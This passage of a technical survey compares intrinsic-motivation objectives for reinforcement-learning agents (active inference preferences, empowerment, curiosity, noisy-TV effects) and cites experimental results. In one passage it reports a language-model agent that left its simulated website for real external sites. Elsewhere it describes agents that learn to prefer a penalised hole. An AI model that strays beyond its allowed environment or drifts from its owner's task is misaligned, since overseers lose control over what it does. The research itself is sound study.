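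$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\left[\ln \tilde{P}(o)\right] - H\left[Q(o \mid a)\right]$$

Sorting on 70% of days makes this mismatch zero, while sorting every day makes it 0.36 nats. The formula contains the evidence objective with its sign reversed, plus a term in $H$, the entropy of what the agent expects to observe, which favours a wide spread of observations.

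Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with a preference distribution that has two peaks. An agent with the evidence objective put almost all its predicted observations in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while an agent with the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The two objectives agree if the preference distribution has only one very sharp peak.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that the divergence objective could explain *probability matching*, which psychologists observe in people. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. This yields 0.82 rewards per choice on average, compared with 0.9 for always choosing the better option. They argue that the extra variety could help in a changing world, but they do not test this experimentally.

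Expected free energy is close to the divergence objective but not identical to it. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, write it as

$$G(a) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\left[H\left[P(o \mid s)\right]\right]$$

The last term, *ambiguity*, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Static on a television screen makes observations more varied, which can lower the divergence, but it raises ambiguity by the same amount. The agent therefore gains only from variety that is informative about the hidden state.

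The 0.7 in a preference distribution is a target for how often the robot sorts, whereas on the Bayesian view it would be the probability that the owner wants sorting. Suppose the owner wants only one of the two jobs, and the probability that it is sorting is 0.7. A robot that sorts on 70% of days then does the right job 58% of the time on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one that always sorts does it 70% of the time. Matching the 0.7 makes sense if the owner wants a mixture of both jobs, but it is a poor way to handle doubt about which one the owner wants.

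### How counts become preferences

So far, a designer has supplied the preferences. An agent can instead learn them with the counting rule that the workshop robot used for its drawer, except that the counts now determine which outcomes the agent tries to bring about. It starts with equal counts, so it has no preference among outcomes and the information term determines its actions. Each time it experiences an outcome, it raises that outcome's count by an amount that depends on a learning rate, then uses the updated preferences to choose its next actions.

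At a learning rate of 1, ten experiences of the same outcome change the counts from 1, 1 and 1 to 11, 1 and 1. The preferred probability of that outcome rises to 0.85, and the other two fall to 0.08 each. The familiar outcome is now worth 2.4 nats ($\ln 11$) more than either of the others. After only two experiences, the difference is 1.1 nats, which already exceeds the 0.69 nats gained by settling a question with two equally likely answers. The agent then seeks out the familiar outcome, so it experiences that outcome more often and its preference grows.

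### Finding a Frisbee without being told to want it

Sajid and colleagues tested active inference on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard environment in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee. Their lake is a 3 × 3 grid, with the Frisbee on one of two squares and a hole on the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has taken 15 steps, and the agent scores 100 for reaching the Frisbee.

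They first compared five agents, with 200 runs of 500 episodes each. Two agents used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each move by trial and error. A Bayesian agent kept counts for rewards and action effects. One active inference agent had a preference of 4 nats for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, and another had no preferences. In half of the experiment, the Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times. The table shows average scores.

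| Agent | Fixed positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent's large advantage after a swap comes mainly from its prior model, which included both arrangements of the lake. It could therefore infer a swap from a single bad episode, while the Bayesian agent had to collect enough new evidence to outweigh its old counts. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a richer model might do as well.

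The agent without preferences reached the Frisbee half the time because the hole was equally informative. Finding either one shows where the other is.

In a further comparison, Sajid and colleagues varied the rewards, converting them into preferences for the active inference agent. They ran 100 agents of each type for 100 episodes. When they rewarded the Frisbee and penalised the hole, the Bayesian and active inference agents behaved almost identically, scoring 99.8 and 99.5 in about three moves. When they removed all rewards, Q-learning moved in circles and scored 0, while the Bayesian agent scored 39.9 and the active inference agent 44.0. Exploring without a reward was therefore not unique to active inference. When they only penalised the hole, all three types scored 0. The Bayesian and active inference agents stayed away from both squares because either might have been the hole.

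### The agent that preferred the hole

Sajid and colleagues then removed the fixed preferences. In 15 runs, the agent could learn how its observations depend on hidden states but could not form preferences. It covered new squares without revisiting old ones, and it kept trying new routes in later episodes.

In another 10 runs, the agent could form preferences but could not improve its model. In some of these runs, it happened to reach the hole first. It could not leave, so it kept observing the same outcome, and the counts for that outcome grew until the agent preferred it. Sajid and colleagues express the agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In other runs, the agent reached the Frisbee and came to prefer that.

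In 10 final runs, the agent learned both its preferences and its model. At first it explored, because it could still learn something from every square. After five episodes it went straight to the hole, though one passage in the paper describes the goal as the preferred square. These few runs in one tiny world show that an agent can learn to seek what the task penalises, but they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

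Sajid and colleagues regard the hole-seeking agent as a success. In their view, an active inference agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up, and this agent has found a niche where it can persist. The argument has some force for animals, since an animal can survive an outcome it has experienced many times. In FrozenLake, however, an agent survives the hole only because the simulation starts a new episode. A real robot might not be able to drive into a hole often enough to form a habit.

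Even a safe habit is no evidence of what a task requires or what a person wants. These agents did not treat a bad score as bad, so they were just as likely to fall into the hole first whether or not the designer penalised it. The fall is therefore not evidence for one candidate task over another. Similarly, if the workshop robot spent its first night spinning on the spot, it might come to prefer spinning, but it would have spun just as much if its owner wanted sorted bolts.

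A supporter could reply that this objection assumes an unstated job, and that an agent with no job has nothing to be wrong about. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the Frisbee-seeking and hole-seeking agents are equally successful, and it gives an owner with a job in mind no reason to expect the robot to do it.

### Settling down in a larger world

A later study, *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), removed rewards from the start and used larger worlds. Its method, Pepper, first trains a neural network to model the environment, then freezes the network and lets only the preferences change. After each episode, Pepper adds what the agent experienced to its counts. The agent can form preferences either over the hidden states that the network infers or over reward signals, which it treats like any other observation.

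In a 16 × 16 FrozenLake that never changed, agents with preferences over states settled in a small part of the map. When the map changed every 20 steps, they kept meeting unfamiliar states, and their preferences stayed uncertain enough for them to explore by long, varied routes. When it changed at every step, their preferences were not uncertain enough for them to explore, and they repeatedly headed for one of two favourite places regardless of the map.

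Agents with preferences over reward signals tended to favour neutral tiles because these covered most of the map. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Both preferences reflected what was common in the environment, so a designer could change them by changing the environment, for example by repainting the room.

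Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward function, a designer loses "the only clear communication channel" for telling the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent, as with autonomous vehicles, unless it learns precise preferences under supervision.

An agent may settle in one area even if it does not learn preferences. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) gave an active inference agent equal preferences for every state except running out of energy. It lived on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners, and had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. The agent stayed close to one source, which kept its energy up and gave it reliable observations. An agent that maximised empowerment behaved similarly.

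Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tried an agent that maximises the variety of its future actions. It travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with a similar lifespan and similarly random choices. Active inference agents explored more when their choices were more random, but they died sooner. The information term therefore does not guarantee wide exploration, although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect agents to explore more in worlds where the uncertainty is less concentrated around food.

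### Hard goals, soft goals and intermediate goals

A designer who wants to keep control can set the preferences by hand, but the form of those preferences affects what the agent learns. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four ways of specifying the same goal. The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner without knowing the effects of their actions. A *hard* goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one square. A *soft* goal spread it across the grid, giving more to squares closer to the target. Some agents also had *intermediate* goals, which specified where to be at each step along one route.

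Torresan and colleagues trained 10 agents of each type for 200 episodes. Each episode allowed four moves, the minimum needed to reach the target, and six of the 256 possible plans reached it.

- With hard intermediate goals, every agent reached the target in every episode from the eighth onwards.
- With soft intermediate goals, the agents took longer to learn. Even after the seventeenth episode, some of them occasionally failed.
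- Without intermediate goals, success fell sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most later episodes. Soft goals did slightly better than hard ones here. The agents spent 15% and 14.2% of their time at the target, where the most they could have spent appears to be 20%.

The agents with intermediate goals kept to one route, so they learned less about the effects of their actions. The agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could make those agents more robust if something blocked a route, but did not test it.

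The mistakes come partly from how the divergence treats uncertainty. Suppose a hard goal puts 92% of the preferred probability on the target and 1% on each of the other eight squares. The divergence for a step is 4.6 nats if the agent is sure it will be on a wrong square, but only 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be. A familiar route that reaches the target on the fourth move passes through three wrong squares, so its total is 13.9. A four-move plan whose results are completely unknown totals 7.6, so it scores better. Intermediate goals remove the problem by making every square on the familiar route the right one for its step, which lowers that route's total to 0.3.

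This gives the agents a reason to try unfamiliar plans beyond the information terms in their objective, and it explains why they sometimes abandon a route that works. Torresan and colleagues point out that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function, in which intermediate goals act as shaping rewards. Setting preferences by hand therefore brings back the problem that learning them was supposed to avoid.

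In a related result, Grimbly and colleagues found that preferences can limit what an agent learns. Their simulated animal had to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen, and learned how its bodily signals relate to these needs. In one version, its preference for food or water grew as it became hungrier or thirstier. That version kept its needs further from fatal levels, so it experienced fewer levels. Its model was slightly better than a baseline agent's for the levels it had experienced, but worse on average across all levels, because it had learned little about the others.

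## Do intrinsic objectives track what tasks reward?

Unlike an agent that learns its own preferences, the workshop robot has an outside task it can fail at, because its owner will eventually judge its work. Until then, it could pursue novelty, information gain or empowerment. Whether this helps depends on how well these objectives agree with the tasks people set, and nothing in the objectives guarantees that they will.

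### A reward and its opposite

Suppose one owner gives a robot a reward of 1 for each tray of bolts it sorts, and another owner, who wants the bolts left mixed, gives it a reward of −1. The best policy for one owner is the worst for the other, but an intrinsic objective does not depend on these rewards, so it ranks the robot's policies in the same order for both.

Now let $R$ be any reward function. Suppose that $R$ and $-R$ are equally likely and that the robot gets no evidence about which one applies. A policy $\pi$ then visits the same states with the same probabilities in either case, so changing the sign of the reward only changes the sign of the return:

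$$V^{\pi}_{-R} = -V^{\pi}_{R}$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{R} + \tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{-R} = 0$$

Under any prior that gives each reward function the same probability as its negative, every policy has an expected return of zero, whether the robot sorts bolts, explores the workshop or stands still.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a version of this for Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence. The measure adds up an agent's expected reward over all well-behaved computable environments, giving more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. If each environment has the same weight as a copy with opposite rewards, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. For example, if an agent always repeats one action, its expected rewards in an environment and in the copy cancel out.

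The equal weights are an assumption, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a language so that the weights are equal, but they note that someone could choose a language in which one simple environment that rewards every agent dominates the total. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves a converse. If a measure of this kind gives zero to every agent that acts the same when rewards and punishments are swapped, then making any agent treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards must reverse the sign of its score.

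The zero result no longer holds if one reward is more likely than its opposite, or if the robot learns about the reward in time to act on it. Suppose the robot has ten trays. If it sorts them all regardless, it averages zero. If it sorts one, then continues after a payment or stops after a fine, it either earns 10 or loses 1, an average of 4.5. If the owner tells it which reward applies before it starts, it earns either 10 or 0, an average of 5.

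An intrinsic objective could help here by bringing the robot to the trays in advance or by giving it practice at sorting. This is consistent with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, because their agents know the reward. An intrinsic objective can therefore help only if it matches regularities in real tasks or if the agent later learns the reward.

### A goal in a dead end

Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated empowerment with an agent in a 10 × 10 maze. Over five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined position to 5.52 bits in the most open one, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the first and about 46 from the second. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the most confined cell. An agent that starts there and maximises empowerment will leave for a more open cell and lose the reward. It would also leave if the reward for each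 step in that cell were −1, and leaving would then avoid the penalty.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) acknowledges this problem with the example of a task that requires holding a pole at a slant. An agent that maximises empowerment would aim for a different position. The paper calls such a task unnatural if nothing else is specified, and says designers would have to state the reward explicitly. It defends empowerment by arguing that maximising it puts the agent roughly where the expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is smallest.

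A corridor of nine cells shows what this defence assumes. An agent in the middle can reach all nine cells within four steps, while an agent at one end can reach only five, so empowerment is higher in the middle. If the goal is equally likely to be in any cell, it is on average 2.2 steps from the middle and 4 steps from the end. But if goals are always at the left end, the agent should wait there. Even if goals are equally likely to be anywhere, waiting in the middle helps only if the agent eventually learns where the goal is and goes to it.

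Some regularities do favour empowerment. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), a simulated agent avoided death and built a bridge to another part of its world without reward for either. Death reduces empowerment to zero because a dead agent's choices have no effect, while a bridge increases it by adding places the agent can reach. The agent calculated empowerment over 15-step action sequences but looked only one step ahead for high values.

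Staying alive and reaching new places help in many tasks, but survival is not always worthwhile. Alexander and Hutter compare two slot machines. A player should never quit a machine that pays between 0 and 1 dollars per play, but should immediately quit one that pays between −1 and 0. An agent that maximises empowerment would treat both machines the same.

A similar mismatch can arise when an intrinsic reward is only a bonus. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods add the bonus to the task reward with a fixed, hand-tuned weight. These methods do not check whether the bonus agrees with long-term task return.

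### Correlations across recorded agents

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) made an early attempt to measure how often the regularities hold. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, they recorded agents playing four games and then calculated how much each agent had achieved on several intrinsic objectives, so they didn't have to train a new agent for each objective.

Their seven agents included one that did nothing and one that acted at random. A third learned from the game score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each of the other four used one of two curiosity methods, ICM or RND, with or without the score. ICM rewards errors in predicting features of the next image. RND rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which tend to be larger for unfamiliar images. All seven agents played three Atari games, and five of them played a wood-collecting task in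 *Minecraft*. This gave 26 agent-environment pairs and 2.1 billion time steps.

To make the calculations manageable, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels. They then counted how often each image and action led to each next image, and estimated three quantities from the counts:

- *Input entropy* is high if an agent saw many different images and divided its time evenly among them.
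- *Information gain* is the fall in uncertainty of a Dirichlet belief about what follows each image and action. The researchers counted each distinct transition only once.
- *Empowerment* is the information that the next image carries about the agent's last action, given the image before it. This measures the control an agent used, not the largest amount available to it.

They also measured similarity to human play by dividing the number of distinct images that both an agent and human players saw by the number that either saw. The table shows the correlations with task reward in each game and overall, and the last column shows the overall correlation with human similarity.

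| Objective | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft | All 26 pairs | Human similarity, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The overall correlations with task reward are positive but moderate. A linear fit on input entropy would account for about 29% of the variation in task reward ($0.54^2$), and one on empowerment for about 17%.

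With only 26 pairs, the correlations are also imprecise. If the pairs were independent, a standard approximation would give 95% intervals of 0.19 to 0.77 for input entropy and 0.03 to 0.69 for empowerment. These intervals overlap too much to tell which objective tracks reward better. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same few learning methods appear in every game. For a single game with seven agents, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% interval of −0.26 to 0.93.

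Some of the agreement between intrinsic objectives and task reward only reflects the difference between active and idle agents. In *Minecraft*, the idle agent had a task reward of zero and the other four had almost identical rewards, between 0.0011 and 0.0013. The correlation of 0.98 comes almost entirely from this gap. Among the four active agents, the published figures show no clear relationship between input entropy and reward.

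The correlation between information gain and task reward also depends on the estimator. It was 0.49 when Matusch and colleagues ignored repeated transitions and −0.44 when they counted them in the usual Bayesian way. Over 80% of the image-action pairs always led to the same next image, so seeing a transition again should teach an agent little, which is a reason to ignore repeats. But they also say they chose to ignore them because it worked better in practice. Since the correlation can change sign with the estimator, it is hard to call information gain a reliable guide to task reward in general.

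Correlations across recorded agents also can't show what happens when an agent maximises an objective. The two agents that learned from curiosity alone provide more direct evidence. In *Breakout*, both scored higher than the PPO agent that learned from the score. Hitting a block with the ball raises the score and changes the picture, so an agent that seeks novelty also tends to score. In *Seaquest*, where the player has to rescue divers and fight enemies, the two curious agents scored 0.18 and 0.14, close to the random agent's 0.15 and far below the PPO agent's 0.76. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ICM agent that learned without the game score had the most empowerment of the seven agents but scored zero. RND scored 0.22 when it learned without the game score and 4.24 when it learned with it.

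The much higher correlations with human play suggest that intrinsic objectives capture something about how people play that a game's score doesn't. However, input entropy and the similarity measure both tend to rise when an agent sees more distinct images, so some of the agreement may come from how they were defined. With a different similarity measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.77 for input entropy and from 0.67 to 0.26 for task reward. Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

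Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, avoided the last problem by giving people no goal. They let 24 adults and 26 children play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a visible score. People who unlocked more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. The researchers suggest that a player can have high information gain by trying many actions that do nothing. Agents rewarded for achievements did better than agents with intrinsic rewards on most exploration scores, and adults did better than the intrinsically motivated agents on every score.

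These correlations may be partly built into the measurements. The researchers described each state by the object in front of the player, the player's inventory and any improvement in health or other needs. Many achievements directly change one of these. The researchers also added up empowerment over all states, so players who discovered more states could get a higher total.

### Control without progress on the task

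Language-model agents show more clearly that empowerment can fail to track task reward. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured empowerment as how much information an agent's action gives about a later state while the agent follows its usual policy. They tested models such as GPT-4o and o3 on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. In three of four types of task, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, possibly because agents could move around the site easily but struggled to reason about prices.

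One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks but performed poorly. In 40% of its attempts, it left the simulated site for external websites, such as the real Reddit. It could reach many different pages there, but none helped with the task.

On customer-service tasks for an airline, larger models had both higher empowerment and higher reward. On similar tasks for a shop, all the models did very badly, and the smaller ones had more empowerment because they invented many invalid commands that produced different error messages. Across all the WebArena comparisons, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39.

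All these agents had task instructions, so the strong correlations show that agents that are good at their tasks often have more control over their surroundings. An agent told only to maximise control might behave like the one that wandered off to other websites.

### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

The most extensive comparison so far tests whether intrinsic motivation prepares an agent for tasks it learns about separately. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 intrinsic objectives into the same kind of agent, based on a system called Dreamer. Dreamer learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policies on sequences that this model imagines. Keller and colleagues sorted the objectives into three families:

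- Nine *curiosity* objectives reward prediction errors, uncertainty or improvement in the agent's predictions.
- Four *entropy* objectives reward the agent for visiting states unlike those it has seen before.
- Eleven *competency* objectives reward outcomes that the agent can reliably control. They include several versions of empowerment and methods that learn distinct skills.

Each agent had separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. The exploration policy was trained to maximise only the intrinsic reward, and its experience trained the world model. A separate network learned to predict task reward, using the task rewards recorded during exploration. The task policy then trained on these predictions in experience simulated by the world model. The task reward did not affect exploration or the world model. Keller and colleagues call the resulting scores "zero-shot" because the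 agent never practised the task in the environment, although it did learn from task rewards.

Reversing every task reward would have left the exploration policy's objective unchanged, but the task policy could have learned to avoid what it previously sought. The experiment therefore measures the value of intrinsic motivation when the agent can find out the reward.

Keller and colleagues let agents explore for a million steps, then tested them on 25 simulated control tasks, such as standing and walking. The agents used body-sensor readings such as joint positions. Many methods matched the performance of agents that had trained on the task itself. Three of the curiosity methods had similar top scores across the 25 tasks.

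The results were much weaker in Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter, where the agents saw only images and explored for five million steps. The best method reached 51% of task-trained performance. A simple reward for prediction error did particularly well, but many entropy and competency methods that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did not beat it here. Keller and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the structure of Craftax, where some achievements require a long sequence of earlier ones. Images alone probably do not explain them, because methods that used images still did well at making a simulated walker stand, walk and run.

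Curiosity also transferred best when agents explored in an environment for standing and then had to walk or run. With body sensors, the leading methods nearly matched task-trained agents and sometimes equalled them. With images, curiosity and entropy methods still did well, but competency methods fell far behind.

Keller and colleagues suspect that competency methods struggle because they have to estimate mutual information from images. These estimates get harder as observations become more complex. Competency methods did better with world models that didn't reconstruct the whole image, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

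The design may also put competency methods at a disadvantage. Agents that learned skills while exploring could not use them afterwards, because the task policy started without them. Keller and colleagues propose that future work let the world model account for skills. Several of their empowerment objectives measured control only one step ahead, and some did not search for the maximum. Ji and colleagues, whose agents did use their skills, got better results from empowerment in Crafter, but they chose to measure it over the inventory. Keller and colleagues' comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using these versions of empowerment to explore from images than against empowerment in general.

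Curiosity methods did not do best in every comparison. In a summary that ranked methods in six settings, they averaged 83 out of 100, compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. But Keller and colleagues included only the best four methods from each family, which meant choosing four of nine for curiosity but using all four for entropy. In another comparison, across nine settings, the entropy method Proto-RL improved performance by an average of 25.8% of the task-trained score, compared with 23.8% for *Never Give Up*, the curiosity method that did best in Craftax after further training. Another entropy method averaged −1.7%, so the choice within a family can matter more than the choice between families.

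*Never Give Up* multiplies a reward for states unlike those in the recent past by a reward for states that are unfamiliar over the agent's whole life. After exploring with this combined reward for five million steps, an agent practised the Craftax task for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps of practice to reach 15.8, so exploration saved about 2.6 million steps on the task. If it saved as many on every new task in the same world, two tasks would be enough to make up for the exploration steps. For a single task, training on it from the start would take fewer steps overall.

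A test with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen also had mixed results. RND learned to operate the microwave in every run, but none of the 24 methods opened the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL succeeded with the bottom burner, 20% of the time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives exact proofs about how well such agents explore, which is a separate question from how they score.

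### Combining curiosity with control

If different objectives fail in different places, combining them might help. *From Curiosity to Competence* tested this in a small grid world with walls, lava that killed the agent and ice that made it slip. One agent kept a table of how often each action had led to each result and used it to calculate its intrinsic rewards.

With information gain alone, this agent discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the random effects of the ice and slid into the lava. With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died. It assumed at first that an untried action could lead anywhere, so unfamiliar places seemed to offer no control. It also had only three actions (move forward, turn left and turn right), which limited its one-step empowerment to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Once it had learned to get three different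 results at its starting point, it could gain almost no empowerment by leaving.

When the researchers added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided places it found hard to control. It discovered more states per death than with either reward alone. This is useful if death is bad for the eventual task, as it usually is, but neither reward encodes that. The researchers introduced that judgement by choosing to count deaths against the agent.

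They also tested whether exploration helped later with a task reward. Agents based on Dreamer first explored environments with only intrinsic rewards, then moved to similar environments with different layouts and only a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked better where actions had predictable effects, and empowerment worked better where they did not. Information gain tended to fail in unpredictable environments because the agents fixated on randomly moving walls. In theory, a perfect measure of information gain would ignore randomness that nobody can learn to predict, but the agents had only an estimate. The combined rewards were generally at least as good as either reward alone, although their advantage in exploring the original grid was smaller for these agents than for the table-based agent.

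### What each side can claim

On many control tasks, exploration without task reward led to performance as good as task training. These tasks share physical regularities, so an agent that has learned how its body moves can use that knowledge in most of them. This supports intrinsic motivation as preparation, but not the stronger claim that the robot can act on one objective and never find out what its owner wants. Empowerment is the leading candidate for such an objective, but it kept one agent at its starting point and was high for another that was browsing the wrong websites.

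Agents' success depends heavily on learning the reward, which supports the Bayesian view. Keller and colleagues' agents could do the tasks because they had a separate network for predicting task reward, and RND did far better in *Montezuma's Revenge* when it was given the game score than when it wasn't. However, none of these agents kept probabilities over possible rewards or planned experiments to distinguish them. Their success is equally compatible with the simpler method of exploring first and learning the reward separately.

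Designers who prefer to shape an agent in advance can argue that someone has to choose the objective, and that the best choice depends on the environment. They have some reason to include empowerment if the workshop has slippery floors and unreliable drawers, but curiosity is probably the better choice if everything works predictably. They would still need to find out which kind of workshop it is, and the experiments cover too few environments to support a general rule.

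A low correlation with task reward is not a failure for an agent meant to form its own preferences. The studies of human play are more relevant to such an agent, because people given no goal in Crafter still gathered materials and made tools. But these people had played other games, and more than half had played *Minecraft*, so their choices do not show what an agent without such experience would prefer.

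## Do intrinsic objectives gather the evidence a later task needs?

Defenders of intrinsic objectives can respond to these mixed scores by arguing that exploration is meant to prepare an agent for later tasks, so it should be judged by the evidence the agent gathers rather than the reward it earns while exploring. Researchers can test this by working out what an agent would learn if it maximised each objective perfectly.

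### The noisy television

Suppose the workshop contains a television, and each press of its remote control switches it to one of 16 channels at random. A robot rewarded for prediction errors might press the remote all night. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) explains why. Its agent receives a reward of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened next. Even if the model is perfect, the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent looks for the most random events it can find. Once the robot has learned how everything in the workshop behaves, each press of the remote still gives $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of reward, while a drawer that opens nine times in ten gives only 0.47 bits on average and a drawer that always opens gives none.

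Burda and colleagues put a television like this into a maze of nine rooms. Without the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed the curious agents drastically, although some still learned to reach the goal with enough training. Burda and colleagues built the maze to show this problem because they had not seen it in their experiments on games.

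Outside games, unpredictable sights are common. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, and proposes that the agent predict only features of the scene that matter to it, such as those it can control, so that it ignores the leaves. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this method still fails when the agent holds the remote control for a noisy TV, because the agent's own actions cause the noise.

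*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares Schmidhuber's reward for improved predictions with a reward for prediction errors, on a grid where half the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 pixels and the other half show random pixels. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for errors had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns. Guessing one half for every pixel would give 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about the only cells it could learn to predict. The agent rewarded for improvement reduced its error on them to 2.94.

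Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure the model's improvement with a second network, which estimates how large the model's error was before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, so it is about zero for a television that was unpredictable before the update and still is. They tested the method in a version of Mountain Car with an extra action that replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. This action cut the share of the environment that their agent explored from 77% to 67%. An agent that predicted only controllable features fell from 91% to 13%. Without the noise, however, four of the six rival methods explored more than theirs, so protecting against noise may reduce exploration in environments without it.

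### An alarm that may never ring

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In *inspection* mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display turns off for good. In *play* mode, the display stays on, but the agent is never told whether the alarm will ring.

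After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On a display step, an active display shows a digit in one of two colours. The digit depends on the button the agent presses, and the colour is random. On an alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm rings, whichever mode it chose. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display. The possible worlds differ only in whether and when the alarm rings.

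Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the records of actions and observations that they produce. Policy $A$ explores at least as well as policy $B$ if a single procedure can turn $A$'s records into records with the same probabilities as $B$'s, in every possible world, without knowing which world is the real one. The procedure may toss coins and may use a longer record than the one it imitates. Its error is

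$$\delta(A, B) = \inf_{G}\, \sup_{w}\; d\big(G(A_w),\, B_w\big)$$

where $A_w$ and $B_w$ are the probabilities of the two policies' records in world $w$, $G$ is the procedure, and $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The formula takes the best procedure and judges it in its worst world. $A$ explores strictly better if the error can be made as small as one likes in one direction but not in the other.

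An agent that inspects can imitate one that plays by copying the alarm steps from its own record and making up the display steps. For the display steps, it chooses buttons as the playing agent would and tosses a coin for each colour. The reverse is harder because the playing agent's record lacks the answer that inspection would give.

Suppose a policy inspects with probability $s$. Stop it after any fixed number of steps, and consider one world where the alarm never rings and another where it rings only after that point. If the agent skipped inspection, its records have the same probabilities in both worlds. The procedure must therefore answer "it will ring" with the same probability $g$ in both. It is wrong with probability $g$ in the first world and $1-g$ in the second. The agent skips inspection with probability $1-s$, so the errors in the two worlds are at least

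$$(1-s)\,g \quad \text{and} \quad (1-s)(1-g)$$

These add up to $1-s$, so the larger is at least $(1-s)/2$. A procedure that gives the answer when it has one, and otherwise guesses at random with equal probability, has this error. The lowest achievable error is therefore $(1-s)/2$, however long the agent waits. This is 0 if the agent always inspects and 1/2 if it never does.

If a later task has payoffs between 0 and 1, using an imitated record instead of the real one lowers the agent's best expected payoff by at most the error. But the test is strict because it evaluates every policy in its worst world. Viteri and colleagues also give the agent a prior, with probability 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings on the first alarm step, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After ten silent alarm steps, the chance that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025, so an agent that played would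 be almost sure of the answer. Skipping inspection would mainly hurt it on early tasks, or if the prior was wrong.

### Rewards that favour the display

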